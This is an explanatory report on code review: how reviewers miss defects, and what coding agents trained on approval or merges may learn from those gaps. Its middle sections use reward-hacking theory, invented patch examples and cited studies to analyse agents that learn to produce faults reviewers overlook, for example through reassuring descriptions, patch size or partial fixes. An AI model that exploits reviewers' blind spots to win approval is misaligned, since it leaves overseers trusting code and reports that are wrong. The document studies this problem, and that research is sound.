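# The limits of human code review and what coding agents trained on approval learn from them

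## Code review, approval and training on approval

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a computer program, usually before the change becomes part of the program. Review is used alongside testing, in which a computer runs the code and compares the results with the expected ones. A satisfied reviewer approves the change, and many projects require this approval before adding it.

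Coding agents are AI systems that can edit code, run tools and submit changes by themselves. They write a growing share of the code that people review. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each piece of work. A reviewer's approval is an obvious candidate because projects already produce it and it comes from people who know the code. But reviewers also approve some code that is wrong. An agent trained to win approval may therefore learn to write either correct code or code whose faults reviewers miss, and developers cannot tell which from the approvals alone.

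### One pull request

A pull request is a set of code changes that an author submits for review before anyone merges them into the project's main code. Suppose a web shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer complains of paying for delivery on an order of exactly 50. A programmer finds the line that compares the total with 50 and changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". She adds a short automated test that checks that an order of 50 euros has no delivery charge. Then she opens a pull request with a description of the complaint and the fix.

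On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, the reviewer finds all this on one page. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, one tab holds the description and discussion, another the results of automated tests, and another the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Here the diff replaces one line and adds half a dozen lines of tests. The reviewer can reach the rest of the program in a few clicks, but may not look at it.

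The tests pass. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that if a project requires certain checks, they must succeed before a pull request can be merged into a protected branch. The reviewer then comments that a bare "50" in the middle of the code is hard to understand and asks for a named constant. The pull request's author makes the change. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. This reviewer approves, and the author merges. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* states that authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and that a person who assigned a task to Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, cannot approve the resulting pull request.

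Suppose the shop's invoice program has its own copy of the delivery rule, which still uses the old comparison. The website offers free delivery, but the invoice charges for it. The diff did not include the invoice program and no test covered it, so the pull request is recorded as a success.

A pull request written by an agent goes through the same process. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of such pull requests, includes one in which Copilot receives a task, writes the code and submits it with a detailed description. A human reviewer then comments, and Copilot makes a further change in response.

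### From inspections to lightweight review

Code review used to take much more work. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the formal inspections that IBM had introduced. The four participants were a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. After studying the material alone, they met and one of them paraphrased the code aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. Sessions stopped at two hours because people found fewer errors after that. The group was not to discuss repairs or better designs, since the inspection "is intended just to find errors!" For systems software, an inspection took 90 to 100 person-hours in total.

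Few organisations work like this today. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, define the modern practice as informal, tool-based and regular. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed about nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review finished in less than four hours. More than 80% of changes went through at most one round of comments and corrections before the reviewer marked them "LGTM", for "looks good to me". Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to, developed a similar practice. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, studied six large projects and found median changes of 11 to 32 lines and reviews lasting hours to days, whereas inspecting a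 large finished piece of work could take weeks.

The lighter process does not necessarily find fewer defects. Rigby and colleagues describe experiments in which inspectors found almost all defects while preparing alone, and in which inspections without a meeting found as many as those with one. If reviews do find less without the old procedure, losing the hours of preparation and the single aim is a more likely cause than losing the meeting.

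Code review no longer has a single aim. When Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft, 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing, 39% ranked improving the code first, and 8% ranked sharing knowledge first. At Google, the employee who introduced review told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to make developers write code that others could understand, and that catching bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) adds two more aims, shared ownership of the code and a record of why changes were made. So an approval can mean that the code is readable and follows the team's conventions, and that a second person now knows about it and noticed nothing wrong. A conscientious reviewer can approve a change without having looked for every defect.

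### Measuring what reviewers miss

The delivery example contains both main kinds of flaw. The forgotten invoice rule is a functional defect, an error that makes the program behave wrongly. The bare "50" is a maintainability issue, a flaw in naming, layout, structure or documentation that leaves behaviour unchanged but makes later work harder.

For functional defects the natural measure is the detection rate, the share of the defects present that reviewers find. Fagan called it error detection efficiency and defined it as

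errors found by an inspection ÷ total errors in the product before inspection × 100.

Measuring the share of errors that review catches requires knowing how many errors there were in total. Fagan estimated that total by adding the errors found later. In a business program at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements, later testing found 8 more, and six months of use turned up none, so the inspections had caught 38 out of 46, or 82%. The true rate may have been lower, because the 46 excludes any errors that nobody had run into by then. Researchers who want a firmer figure place known errors, called seeded defects, in the code before giving it to reviewers.

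Review records from real projects rarely allow this. They may instead provide found-defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines reviewed, which depends on how bad the code was as well as how good the reviewers were. A third measure, the false approval rate, is the share of incorrect code that reviewers judge correct. Unlike the detection rate, it counts verdicts on pieces of code rather than defects.

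An invented example shows how they differ. Reviewers read ten changes of 100 lines each, five correct and five incorrect. They reject any change in which they find a defect and approve the rest. In every version of the example, they find eight defects in total across the ten changes.

| Case | Defects present | Where the eight found defects lie | Detection rate | Found-defect density | False approval rate |
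|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, four in each incorrect change | All in two changes | 40% | 8 per 1,000 lines | 60% |
| B | 20, four in each incorrect change | Spread over all five | 40% | 8 per 1,000 lines | 0% |
| C | 10, two in each incorrect change | All in four changes | 80% | 8 per 1,000 lines | 20% |

The density is the same in every case, even though the reviewers in case C were twice as good at finding the defects present. Cases A and B differ only in where the found defects were, yet three incorrect changes out of five get through in A and none get through in B.

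Published figures often fit none of these definitions exactly. Open-source projects do not record defects found, so Rigby and colleagues counted issues discussed, which include questions and false alarms. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a result from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in changes that were then approved. That figure is a share of reviews, whereas a detection rate is a share of defects and a false approval rate is a share of incorrect changes. It does show that approved code with bugs is not rare.

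Reviewers miss some defects more often than others. In this report, a blind spot is any feature of a change or of the review situation that lowers the detection rate.

### Reward, proxy and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that outputs with a high reward become more probable. Nobody has to supply the right answer. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes training a coding model with a reward of 1 if the model's repair passes all of a set of tests and 0 otherwise, with no credit for style or method.

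The reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Let T(x, y) be the true value of output y on task x, which nobody can observe directly, and P(x, y) the reward used in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a reward misspecified when P ranks outputs differently from T. Suppose the full repair of the delivery rule, which also changes the invoice program, raises questions and is approved 85 times in 100, while the partial repair looks simple and is approved 95 times in 100. If approval is the reward, P ranks the partial repair above the full one even though the full repair has the higher true value, so the reward is misspecified.

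Reward hacking is raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A standard example, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) credits to Amodei and colleagues, is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its cameras. Language models rarely fail this obviously. According to the survey, they learn to look good under evaluation while missing the underlying goal, and because the reward and real quality often rise together early in training, it is easy to overlook when they later diverge.

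The model need not intend this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that keeping the outputs that score well can be enough to make an evaluator's mistake common, even if the untrained model rarely triggers it and nothing in the model represents it as a weakness. Suppose an agent writes four repairs for the delivery bug. Two are complete, one omits the invoices, and one fails the tests. The reviewer approves the first three, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and training makes the repair that omits the invoices more probable along with the complete ones.

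The same paper also cautions that an imperfect measure does not necessarily lead to hacking, since a crude score can still rank the outputs of a particular task correctly. Automated tests are imperfect measures too, because a test suite checks only part of what a program should do. In the delivery example, the tests and the reviewer failed at the same place.

### How approval becomes a reward

A merge is the easiest event to turn into a number, with 1 for a pull request the project merges and 0 for one it closes unmerged. Data of this kind is plentiful. Li and colleagues gathered 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, up to August 2025, for research. For a subset from the more popular projects, the dataset also includes reviewers' verdicts and comments on particular lines.

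A merge is a noisy label of quality, though. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make programs faster and found that the strongest correlate of a merge was how the project had treated earlier pull requests from agents. Descriptions, tests and attached measurements did not detectably distinguish merged fixes from rejected ones, but projects merged fixes that removed code more often than fixes that added machinery. These findings are correlations. In training, a project's history would mostly add noise to the reward because an agent cannot change it, but the agent can learn to adjust the shape of its fixes.

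Feedback from accepted edits arrives faster. When an agent works inside a programmer's editor, the programmer keeps, changes or rejects each suggestion, and that response can be used as a reward in training, as it has been at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. It is less clear what acceptance measures. Li and colleagues cite work by Ziegler and others in which the acceptance rate of suggestions was a better predictor of how productive programmers felt than coarse measures of output were, but programmers can feel productive even when their code is incorrect.

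A developer has to convert review comments into a score before training an agent on them. The developer could count a request for changes as a penalty, or could train a separate reward model on past reviews to predict what a reviewer would decide, and use that prediction as the score. The reward model would score code without waiting for people, but its training data would label code as "approved" even where reviewers had overlooked a defect, so it would tend to miss the same kinds of defects.

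Google already runs a similar loop without training a model. In its review tool, authors and reviewers can click "Not useful" on warnings from automated checkers. Sadowski and colleagues report that Google fixes or disables checkers that collect many such clicks, and that this is critical for keeping developers' trust. The process presumably removes many bad warnings, and it might also remove a checker whose warnings are correct but tiresome.

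Fagan insisted that inspection results were for the programmer's own benefit and that managers should never use them to appraise programmers. Training on approval judges a coding agent only by the review result. The harm this does depends on the blind spot. If reviewers merely overlook a defect, the reward doesn't discourage it, but if the feature that hides the defect also makes approval more likely, the reward pushes the agent towards that feature. Which reviewer blind spots would such a reward teach an agent to use?

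## What theory predicts when approval is the reward

Training on approval can go wrong at two steps: when a reviewer judges the code, and when a developer turns that judgement into a reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate these steps by distinguishing three rewards. True correctness is what experts with unlimited time would establish. Human judgement is the verdict of the people who evaluate the work, who are typically short of time. The training signal is the reward used in training, usually an automatic imitation of human judgement, because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

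The delivery repair that omits the invoices shows a gap between human judgement and correctness. A reward model trained on past reviews adds a second gap, between the training signal and human judgement. If reviewers mostly approved pull requests with long descriptions, the reward model may give a high score to a patch with a long description and code that plainly doesn't work, even though a person would reject it at once.

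Wen and colleagues argue that a model does less harm if it exploits flaws in the training signal without also misleading people, because people who see the bad output can refuse it. Exploiting only the signal is also easier, because the model is trained directly on it. To mislead people as well, the model has to learn something that also works on human judgement. This can happen because the training signal inherits people's weaknesses, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment, training raised people's approval of programs far more than the programs' correctness. When merges themselves are the reward, the training signal is human judgement, so the only remaining gap is between that judgement and correctness.

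### Optimising a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A policy is an agent's rule, possibly a random one, for choosing what to do. Write J for the average reward that a policy earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

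so that moving from π to π′ looks like progress and is a loss. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never gain reward by doing worse overall. If the owner rewards it for the attic alone, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

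Skalse and colleagues prove that once an agent may choose any random mixture of behaviours, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Approval is not constant and does not rank policies perfectly, so it is hackable. But this means only that there is some pair of policies in which the one with higher approval has lower true reward. The definition does not establish whether training would move from the better policy to the worse one, and Skalse and colleagues call it conservative.

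Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where training does go. They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges, had it compare 100,000 pairs of outputs, and trained smaller reward models on the results. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. In one of their methods the computer generates n outputs and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. There the gain in gold score followed

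R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from what the original model would produce. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, after which further optimisation does harm. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculate that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is not the limiting term, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

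Both papers used a reward model in place of human judges as the standard of truth, so their curves describe the gap between the training signal and human judgement. Collecting more reviews slowly narrows that gap. It doesn't narrow the gap between human judgement and correctness, because reviews by people who cannot see a defect contain no information about it, however many are collected.

### A thousand patches

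A small invented example illustrates that second gap. An agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 700 are correct, 150 have an easily seen defect, and 150 have a hard-to-see defect. Reviewers catch 60% of the easily seen defects and 20% of the hard-to-see ones. They approve every correct patch and every defective patch whose defect they miss. The developer retrains the agent on only the approved patches. The agent then writes the three kinds of patch in the same proportions as in the approved set, and the process repeats.

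In the first round, reviewers approve 700 correct patches, 60 with easily seen defects and 120 with hard-to-see ones, 880 in all. Correct patches therefore make up 700/880, or 79.5%, of the agent's next batch. In general, the next share of each kind of patch equals its current share times its approval rate, divided by the average approval rate.

| Per 1,000 patches written (rounded) | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
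|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 795 | 854 |
| Easily seen defect | 150 | 68 | 29 |
| Hard-to-see defect | 150 | 136 | 117 |
| Detection rate on the defects present | 40% | 33% | 28% |
| Defective patches that reviewers approve | 180 | 136 | 105 |

Training on approval improves the code and also lowers the share of defects that reviewers catch. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but training has removed most of the defects they were good at catching. The team is still better off, because fewer defective patches get through each round. After ten rounds, almost 98% of patches are correct, and reviewers catch only about a fifth of the remaining defects.

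Approval is hackable here by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, because an agent can win more approval with fewer correct patches. One with 70% correct patches and 30% easily seen defects wins approval 82% of the time, while one with 65% correct patches and 35% hard-to-see defects wins it 93% of the time. Retraining never shifts the agent from the first mix to the second. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that fits this outcome better, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward leaves the true reward lower than under a baseline policy. With the original agent as the baseline, these thousand patches involve no reward hacking.

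The convergence is an instance of a general result. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a generative model on outputs chosen according to a reward model maximises the expected reward. Retraining on approved patches therefore favours whatever reviewers approve most often, which in the example is correct code.

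### Which assumptions carry the result

The example assumes that reviewers approve every correct patch and catch each kind of defect at a fixed rate, that the agent reproduces the mix of approved patches without adding new kinds, and that the tasks stay equally hard.

Dropping the first assumption can reverse the result. Suppose reviewers approve only 75% of correct patches, perhaps because complete repairs are longer and raise more questions, and everything else stays the same. Patches with hard-to-see defects, which reviewers approve 80% of the time, now have the highest approval rate. The correct share still rises for three rounds, from 70% to 74.5%, 76.6% and 77.4%, so a developer who checked at that point would find steady improvement. It begins to fall in the fourth round, and after 24 rounds fewer than half the patches are correct.

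Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, provide the theory behind this turn. They model training as natural selection among kinds of output and show that its direction depends on

J = (approval rate of correct outputs) − (approval rate of incorrect outputs).

If J is positive, incorrect outputs die out, and if it is negative, they take over. When Rad and colleagues corrupted the test results used to train a model on Python tasks, learning turned into unlearning at J = 0, as the theory predicts. If a reviewer approves 75% of correct outputs and 60% of incorrect ones, J starts at 0.15. As selection removes the defects that are easy to see, the false approval rate climbs past 75% and J becomes negative. Rad and colleagues note that the two rates may drift during training. A reviewer whose approvals are informative at first may therefore become misleading as the agent's mistakes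 change.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a related trade-off in retraining on data filtered by an imperfect verifier. Filtering removes random error but adds the verifier's bias, so retraining helps only while the error removed is larger than the bias added.

Reviewers who rarely find anything to reject might also start to read less carefully, which would lower every detection rate. If they still approved all correct patches, this would slow the improvement but not reverse it, because a defective patch could never have a better chance of approval than a correct one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies the general case in which exposure to a model's outputs changes what people prefer. Training only on user-selected outputs then amplifies initial biases until one kind of output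 dominates, and which kind depends on which had an early advantage. Mixing in enough reference data from elsewhere gives a single stable outcome instead. For a coding agent, the reference data might be human-written patches. These would have defects of their own, so their quality would matter as much as their quantity.

If the team gives the agent harder tasks as its skill improves, the share of its work that is correct may stay the same.

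### Selection, learning and intent

Before any retraining, the 880 approved patches contain twice as many hard-to-see defects as easy-to-see ones. This is a selection effect, and it would be the same if people had written the patches. So if an agent's merged code contains mostly subtle faults, that is no evidence that the agent learned to write them.

A learned change shows up in the agent's patches before anyone reviews them. In the original example, hard-to-see defects fall from 150 to 117 per thousand patches, so the agent has learned to produce fewer of them even though the detection rate has dropped. With the 75% rate, these defects rise from 150 to 170 and then 187, so the agent has learned to produce more of what reviewers tend to miss. The detection rate alone would not distinguish the two agents.

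Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made this comparison with automated tests in place of the reviewer. Two copies of a small coding model were trained on the same 250 programming tasks. One was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which some wrong programs also pass. The other had to pass about a hundred extra tests per task. About 15% of the first copy's rewarded programs failed the extra tests, although a closer audit confirmed only about half of these as wrong. The share that failed barely changed over 400 training steps. Before training, the model already produced mostly the same wrong answers when its output was filtered through the original tests. On new tasks, the two copies' final scores differed by 0.2 percentage points. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach new ones, over this length of training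 and for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models and longer training could produce different results.

An agent can learn to use a blind spot without intending to, as the example of the four delivery repairs showed. Wen and colleagues call misleading output "unintended" because the developers did not intend it, and do not address what the model was aiming at. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow an "as if" position from economics, which requires only that an agent behave as though it were maximising its evaluation. Approval rates alone cannot distinguish such an agent from one that deliberately conceals its faults.

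### Conditions for learning a blind spot

If a feature of a patch, such as its size or the wording of its description, makes defects harder to find, an agent can learn to use that feature only if its output already varies in it. Training changes how likely the agent is to produce each kind of output, and in the model of Rad and colleagues, a kind that starts with zero probability stays at zero. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified language model that wrong rewards barely affect training if they fall on outputs that are improbable enough at the start. The agent also has to control the feature. For example, if reviewers miss more defects late in the day, an agent that cannot choose when they read its work cannot learn to take advantage of this.

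The feature must also raise approval overall, and making defects harder to find does not guarantee this. Suppose 30% of an agent's patches are wrong and the feature halves the detection rate from 40% to 20%. That adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 percentage points of approval. If the feature also annoys reviewers and they reject an extra 10% of correct patches, it lowers approval by 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, and training discourages it. On hard tasks, where perhaps 80% of patches are wrong, the same feature gains 16 points and loses 2. The pressure to exploit reviewers' blind spots is therefore greatest on tasks the agent usually gets wrong, while an agent that is nearly always right gains almost nothing from hiding its mistakes.

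An agent will learn to use reviewers' blind spot only if doing so takes less effort than being correct. Wang and Huang analyse this with an economic model in which an agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality and the evaluator measures only some of them. In the agent's behaviour, a measured dimension has weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one has weight (1 − λ)w, where w is the dimension's true importance, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour. Suppose readability and compatibility with code outside the diff are equally important (w = 1 for both), but reviewers judge only readability (r = 1). If λ = 0.5, readability has weight 1 and compatibility has weight 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent then spends 80% of its effort on readability and 20% on compatibility, while an ideal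 agent would split its effort evenly.

Wang and Huang's theorem, which they present as showing that reward hacking is inevitable, compares the agent with an ideal one that has the same total effort. It therefore does not imply that training makes the code worse than it was before. Cutting corners also saves no effort where correct code is at least as easy to write as code that merely looks correct.

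If these conditions hold, the damage depends on what other behaviour accompanies the rewarded feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still calculated mostly correctly. When the word was "python", the model wrote program-like text and then stated an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with an accurate checker. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the behaviour occurred at the start and how compatible it was with correct answers. By analogy, an agent that learned to write reassuring descriptions might still write reasonable code, while one that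 learned to avoid difficult parts of a task would lose the ability to do them.

### Reverts and other delayed signals

The last condition is that nothing later punishes the agent. A defect that reviewers miss can still be discovered when users complain or a test fails, and a programmer may then revert the change, undoing the merge. A developer who waits for such events before finalizing the reward can remove the advantage an agent gets from reviewers' blind spots. *RLHS* (2025) supports this in theory: people who give feedback after seeing the consequences of an AI's advice, even simulated ones, generally produce a better-aligned system than people who must guess at them.

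Even infrequent reverts can remove the advantage of defective patches. Suppose reviewers approve 75% of correct patches and 80% of patches with hard-to-see defects. If the team later reverts one in sixteen of the approved defective patches and the developer drops those from the training data, the effective approval rate for defective patches falls to 75%, the same as for correct ones. If the team reverts a larger share, correct patches have the higher effective rate, provided the team does not revert correct patches too.

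Egashira and colleagues tested something similar by occasionally replacing their faulty checker with an accurate one. Using the accurate checker for one training step in ten brought the milder cases close to normal final performance. In the cases where training had collapsed, preventing the collapse required the accurate checker at every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct work. Reverts might likewise restore correctness without removing the habit that had won approval.

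Real reverts miss faults that an accurate checker would catch. When a customer complains about the invoice, a programmer will probably correct the invoice program in a new pull request rather than revert the original patch, which stays recorded as "approved". Other defects surface after the agent's next version has finished training. Reverts therefore penalize faults that are visible, quick to appear and easy to trace. Patches whose faults escape both the reviewer and a revert keep their reward.

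### Whether correct code is the easiest to get approved

Correct code may be the easiest kind to get approved, which would give an agent little reason to learn anything else. Cursor makes a version of this argument when it says real users are hard to fool. The original thousand patches support this argument, as does Zhang's finding that weak tests did little measurable harm to performance on new tasks.

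But the argument concerns averages, whereas common training methods compare a group of attempts at the same task and reinforce those that earn higher rewards. On a task that the agent rarely gets right, every approved attempt may be wrong. Zhang found this in 12 to 14% of the groups in which at least one program passed the weak tests. On tasks where every program that passed the weak tests in an initial sample failed the stronger ones, only 15% of the groups with mixed rewards contained a correct solution.

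Shang and colleagues identify another obstacle, which is that training reinforces rare outputs slowly. In their simplest case, an output's probability changes at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between the output's reward and the average reward. A partial repair that the agent writes often and reviewers usually like can therefore keep a complete repair rare for a very long time, even if reviewers prefer the complete one. If they prefer the partial repair, as with the invoices, the complete one may never become as likely.

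Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and concluded that harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Their conclusion fits the conditions above, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most tasks were mathematical, and the checkers were programs or language models. For human reviewers, the counter-argument is most convincing on routine tasks that the agent usually gets right. On hard tasks, its strength depends on how often reviewers approve the agent's wrong patches compared with its correct ones.

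## Review records on change size and reading speed

Review tools record how long each diff was, how much time reviewers spent on it and what they objected to. Much of the standard advice on reviewing is based on these records, including the recommended limits of 200 to 400 lines at a time, 300 to 500 lines an hour and 60 to 90 minutes per session. If reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in long diffs, a coding agent has some control over how much they miss, because it can write more or less code and can split its work into several pull requests.

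### The Cisco study

All three limits are based heavily on one study. In 2006 SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, finished studying the team at Cisco Systems that made MeetingPlace, a teleconferencing product. It published the full results in a free book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, and a summary in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change before it entered the shared code. SmartBear collected data from 2,500 of these reviews, covering 3.2 million lines. The developers used SmartBear's tool, Code Collaborator, which showed old and new code side by side and logged lines, person-hours and defects. An author could add a change only once all its reviewers agreed that no defects remained.

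These totals average 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the maximum that SmartBear later recommended. A few very large reviews presumably raise the average, but the study still covers a different range of change sizes from Google's, where the median change modified 24 lines.

SmartBear considered the defects logged in the tool unreliable, so its researchers drew 300 reviews at random and read the discussions, Mike Conley reports in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post about the book's chapter on Cisco. They counted a defect whenever a review led to a code change that would not have happened otherwise. The request for a named constant in the delivery example would count as a defect, but the invoice rule would not, because everybody overlooked it. When the researchers calculated defects per line, they probably counted more than working code.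 SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that code review metrics should count every line in a file because reviewers often find problems in comments.

Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines across the 300 reviews. They found none in 61% of the reviews, and in the rest the density was spread fairly evenly between 10 and 130.

### Where the three limits come from

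SmartBear based its size limit on a chart that plots the density of defects found against the number of lines under review. Below 200 lines, the density was often several times the average, and above 200 it dropped steeply. It concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

Conley quotes the book as finding that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were above average at uncovering defects, while above 450 lines an hour, defect density was below average in 87% of cases. The summary in AgileConnection derives the time limit from the other two limits, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour, and adds that people's performance generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated work.

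Defects found per hour varied much less with size. In 94% of reviews, long or short, reviewers found fewer than 20 an hour, and SmartBear advises teams to expect about 15. This matters for the speed limit because

defects per line = defects per hour ÷ lines per hour.

A hypothetical reviewer who always finds 15 defects an hour has a defect density of 50 per thousand lines at 300 lines an hour, 33 at 450 and 15 at 1,000. The average density was 32, so this reviewer drops below average at about 470 lines an hour, almost exactly where the Cisco reviewers did. The threshold may just be the point where a smooth curve crosses the average, rather than a speed at which reviewers suddenly start missing more defects.

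A steady hourly rate of finding defects has two possible explanations. Reviewers may need about four minutes of attention to find each defect, so those who hurry miss more. Or the defects may take up the time, because reviewers have to understand each one, write it up and discuss it. In that case, reviews of clean code would be fast because there were no defects to deal with, and telling reviewers to slow down would achieve little. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, and the Cisco records don't separate them.

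Another problem with the size chart is that a single defect gives a small change a high density. One defect in a 20-line change is 50 per thousand lines, and two are 100, so a density of 10 or 30 is impossible. A chart of individual reviews will therefore have its highest points among the small changes even if the code is equally good and the reviewers equally careful at every size.

### The same density from two detection rates

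Suppose reviewers find 30 defects per thousand lines in small changes and 10 in large ones. The difference could be because large changes contain fewer defects per thousand lines, because reviewers catch a smaller share of them, or both.

| Per 1,000 lines | Defects present | Detection rate | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Large changes, if reviewers miss more | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
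| Large changes, if there is less to find | 16.7 | 60% | 10 | 6.7 |

If the explanation is that reviewers miss more defects in large changes, they let through twice as many per line as in small ones, and a team could halve the number missed by splitting large changes up. If large changes instead contain fewer defects per line, reviewers let through a third as many per line as in small ones, and splitting the changes gains nothing.

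Large changes quite plausibly contain fewer defects per line. A diff of 2,000 lines may consist mostly of renamed functions, generated code, or long repetitive tests. SmartBear's own rule of thumb in AgileConnection is that reviewers should find at least 50 defects per thousand lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code, so the kind of code alone can halve the density. Reviewers' standards also vary. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's that a team that knows some code is risky gives it to its best people and then reviews it with extra care, recording many small "defects" that it would let pass elsewhere.

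SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* states that reviewing 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes "should yield 70-90% defect discovery". The Cisco defect densities cannot support this rate because they count only the defects reviewers found. The same page offers a trial of Collaborator, SmartBear's review tool, and another SmartBear page advertises a white paper with the claim that defect density is "almost zero after 400" lines.

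SmartBear sells review software, so it has a clear reason to report that reviews with its tool find as many defects as formal inspections in less than a fifth of the time. The evidence for that claim is weak. As Conley notes, Cisco ran no formal inspections alongside the study, so SmartBear had to compare its results with other people's studies of other software. The commercial interest casts less doubt on the 400-line limit, since the company has no obvious reason to prefer it to a limit of 800.

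Another result from Cisco shows how hard it is to interpret a low defect density. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers. The defect density in these reviews never exceeded 30 per thousand lines and was most often zero. Writing the notes may have led authors to find their own mistakes first, or reading them may have led reviewers to check the code only against the notes. SmartBear read 300 of the annotated reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and discussing other parts of the code, and concluded that the notes helped. Conley found the second explanation more convincing and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines, which the book does not report. SmartBear's reading does not rule out that explanation, because reviewers who argue with some notes may still accept others too easily. Coding agents routinely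 submit explanations with their code, and when a reviewer finds no defects, the agent may have caught its mistakes while writing the explanation, or the reviewer may have relied on it too much.

### Counting the defects that escaped

Records are much more informative if they include the defects the review missed. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) uses data of this kind from the personal software process, a training method in which programmers log the size of each program, the time each step takes and the defects they find at each step. A programmer reviews her own code before compiling it (translating it into a form the computer can run) and testing it. Any defect found in those later steps counts as missed by the review. This gives a detection rate like Fagan's, and it too leaves out defects that nobody ever found.

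Kemerer and Paulk analysed two sets of data from training courses, one covering 371 programs and the other 246. Review speed significantly affected the share of defects removed, even after they allowed for developer ability and other features of the process. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found more than half of the defects in the code and nearly two-thirds of those in the designs. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a later analysis of data from the same courses, found that design reviews detected 53% of the defects introduced during design.

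This is better evidence than the Cisco densities that fast readers miss more defects, since a program with few defects does not by itself lower the detection rate. It also makes SmartBear's 70 to 90% look optimistic, because these programmers read at less than half of Cisco's maximum speed and probably still missed a large minority of the defects in their code.

But these programmers were reading their own code, mostly course exercises. An author knows what each line is for, while a reviewer has to work it out, but an author who misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again when rereading. Some of the defects were also slips that the compiler would have reported, and code in a pull request usually compiles already. The share of defects found may therefore not carry over to pull requests, though the effect of reading speed could.

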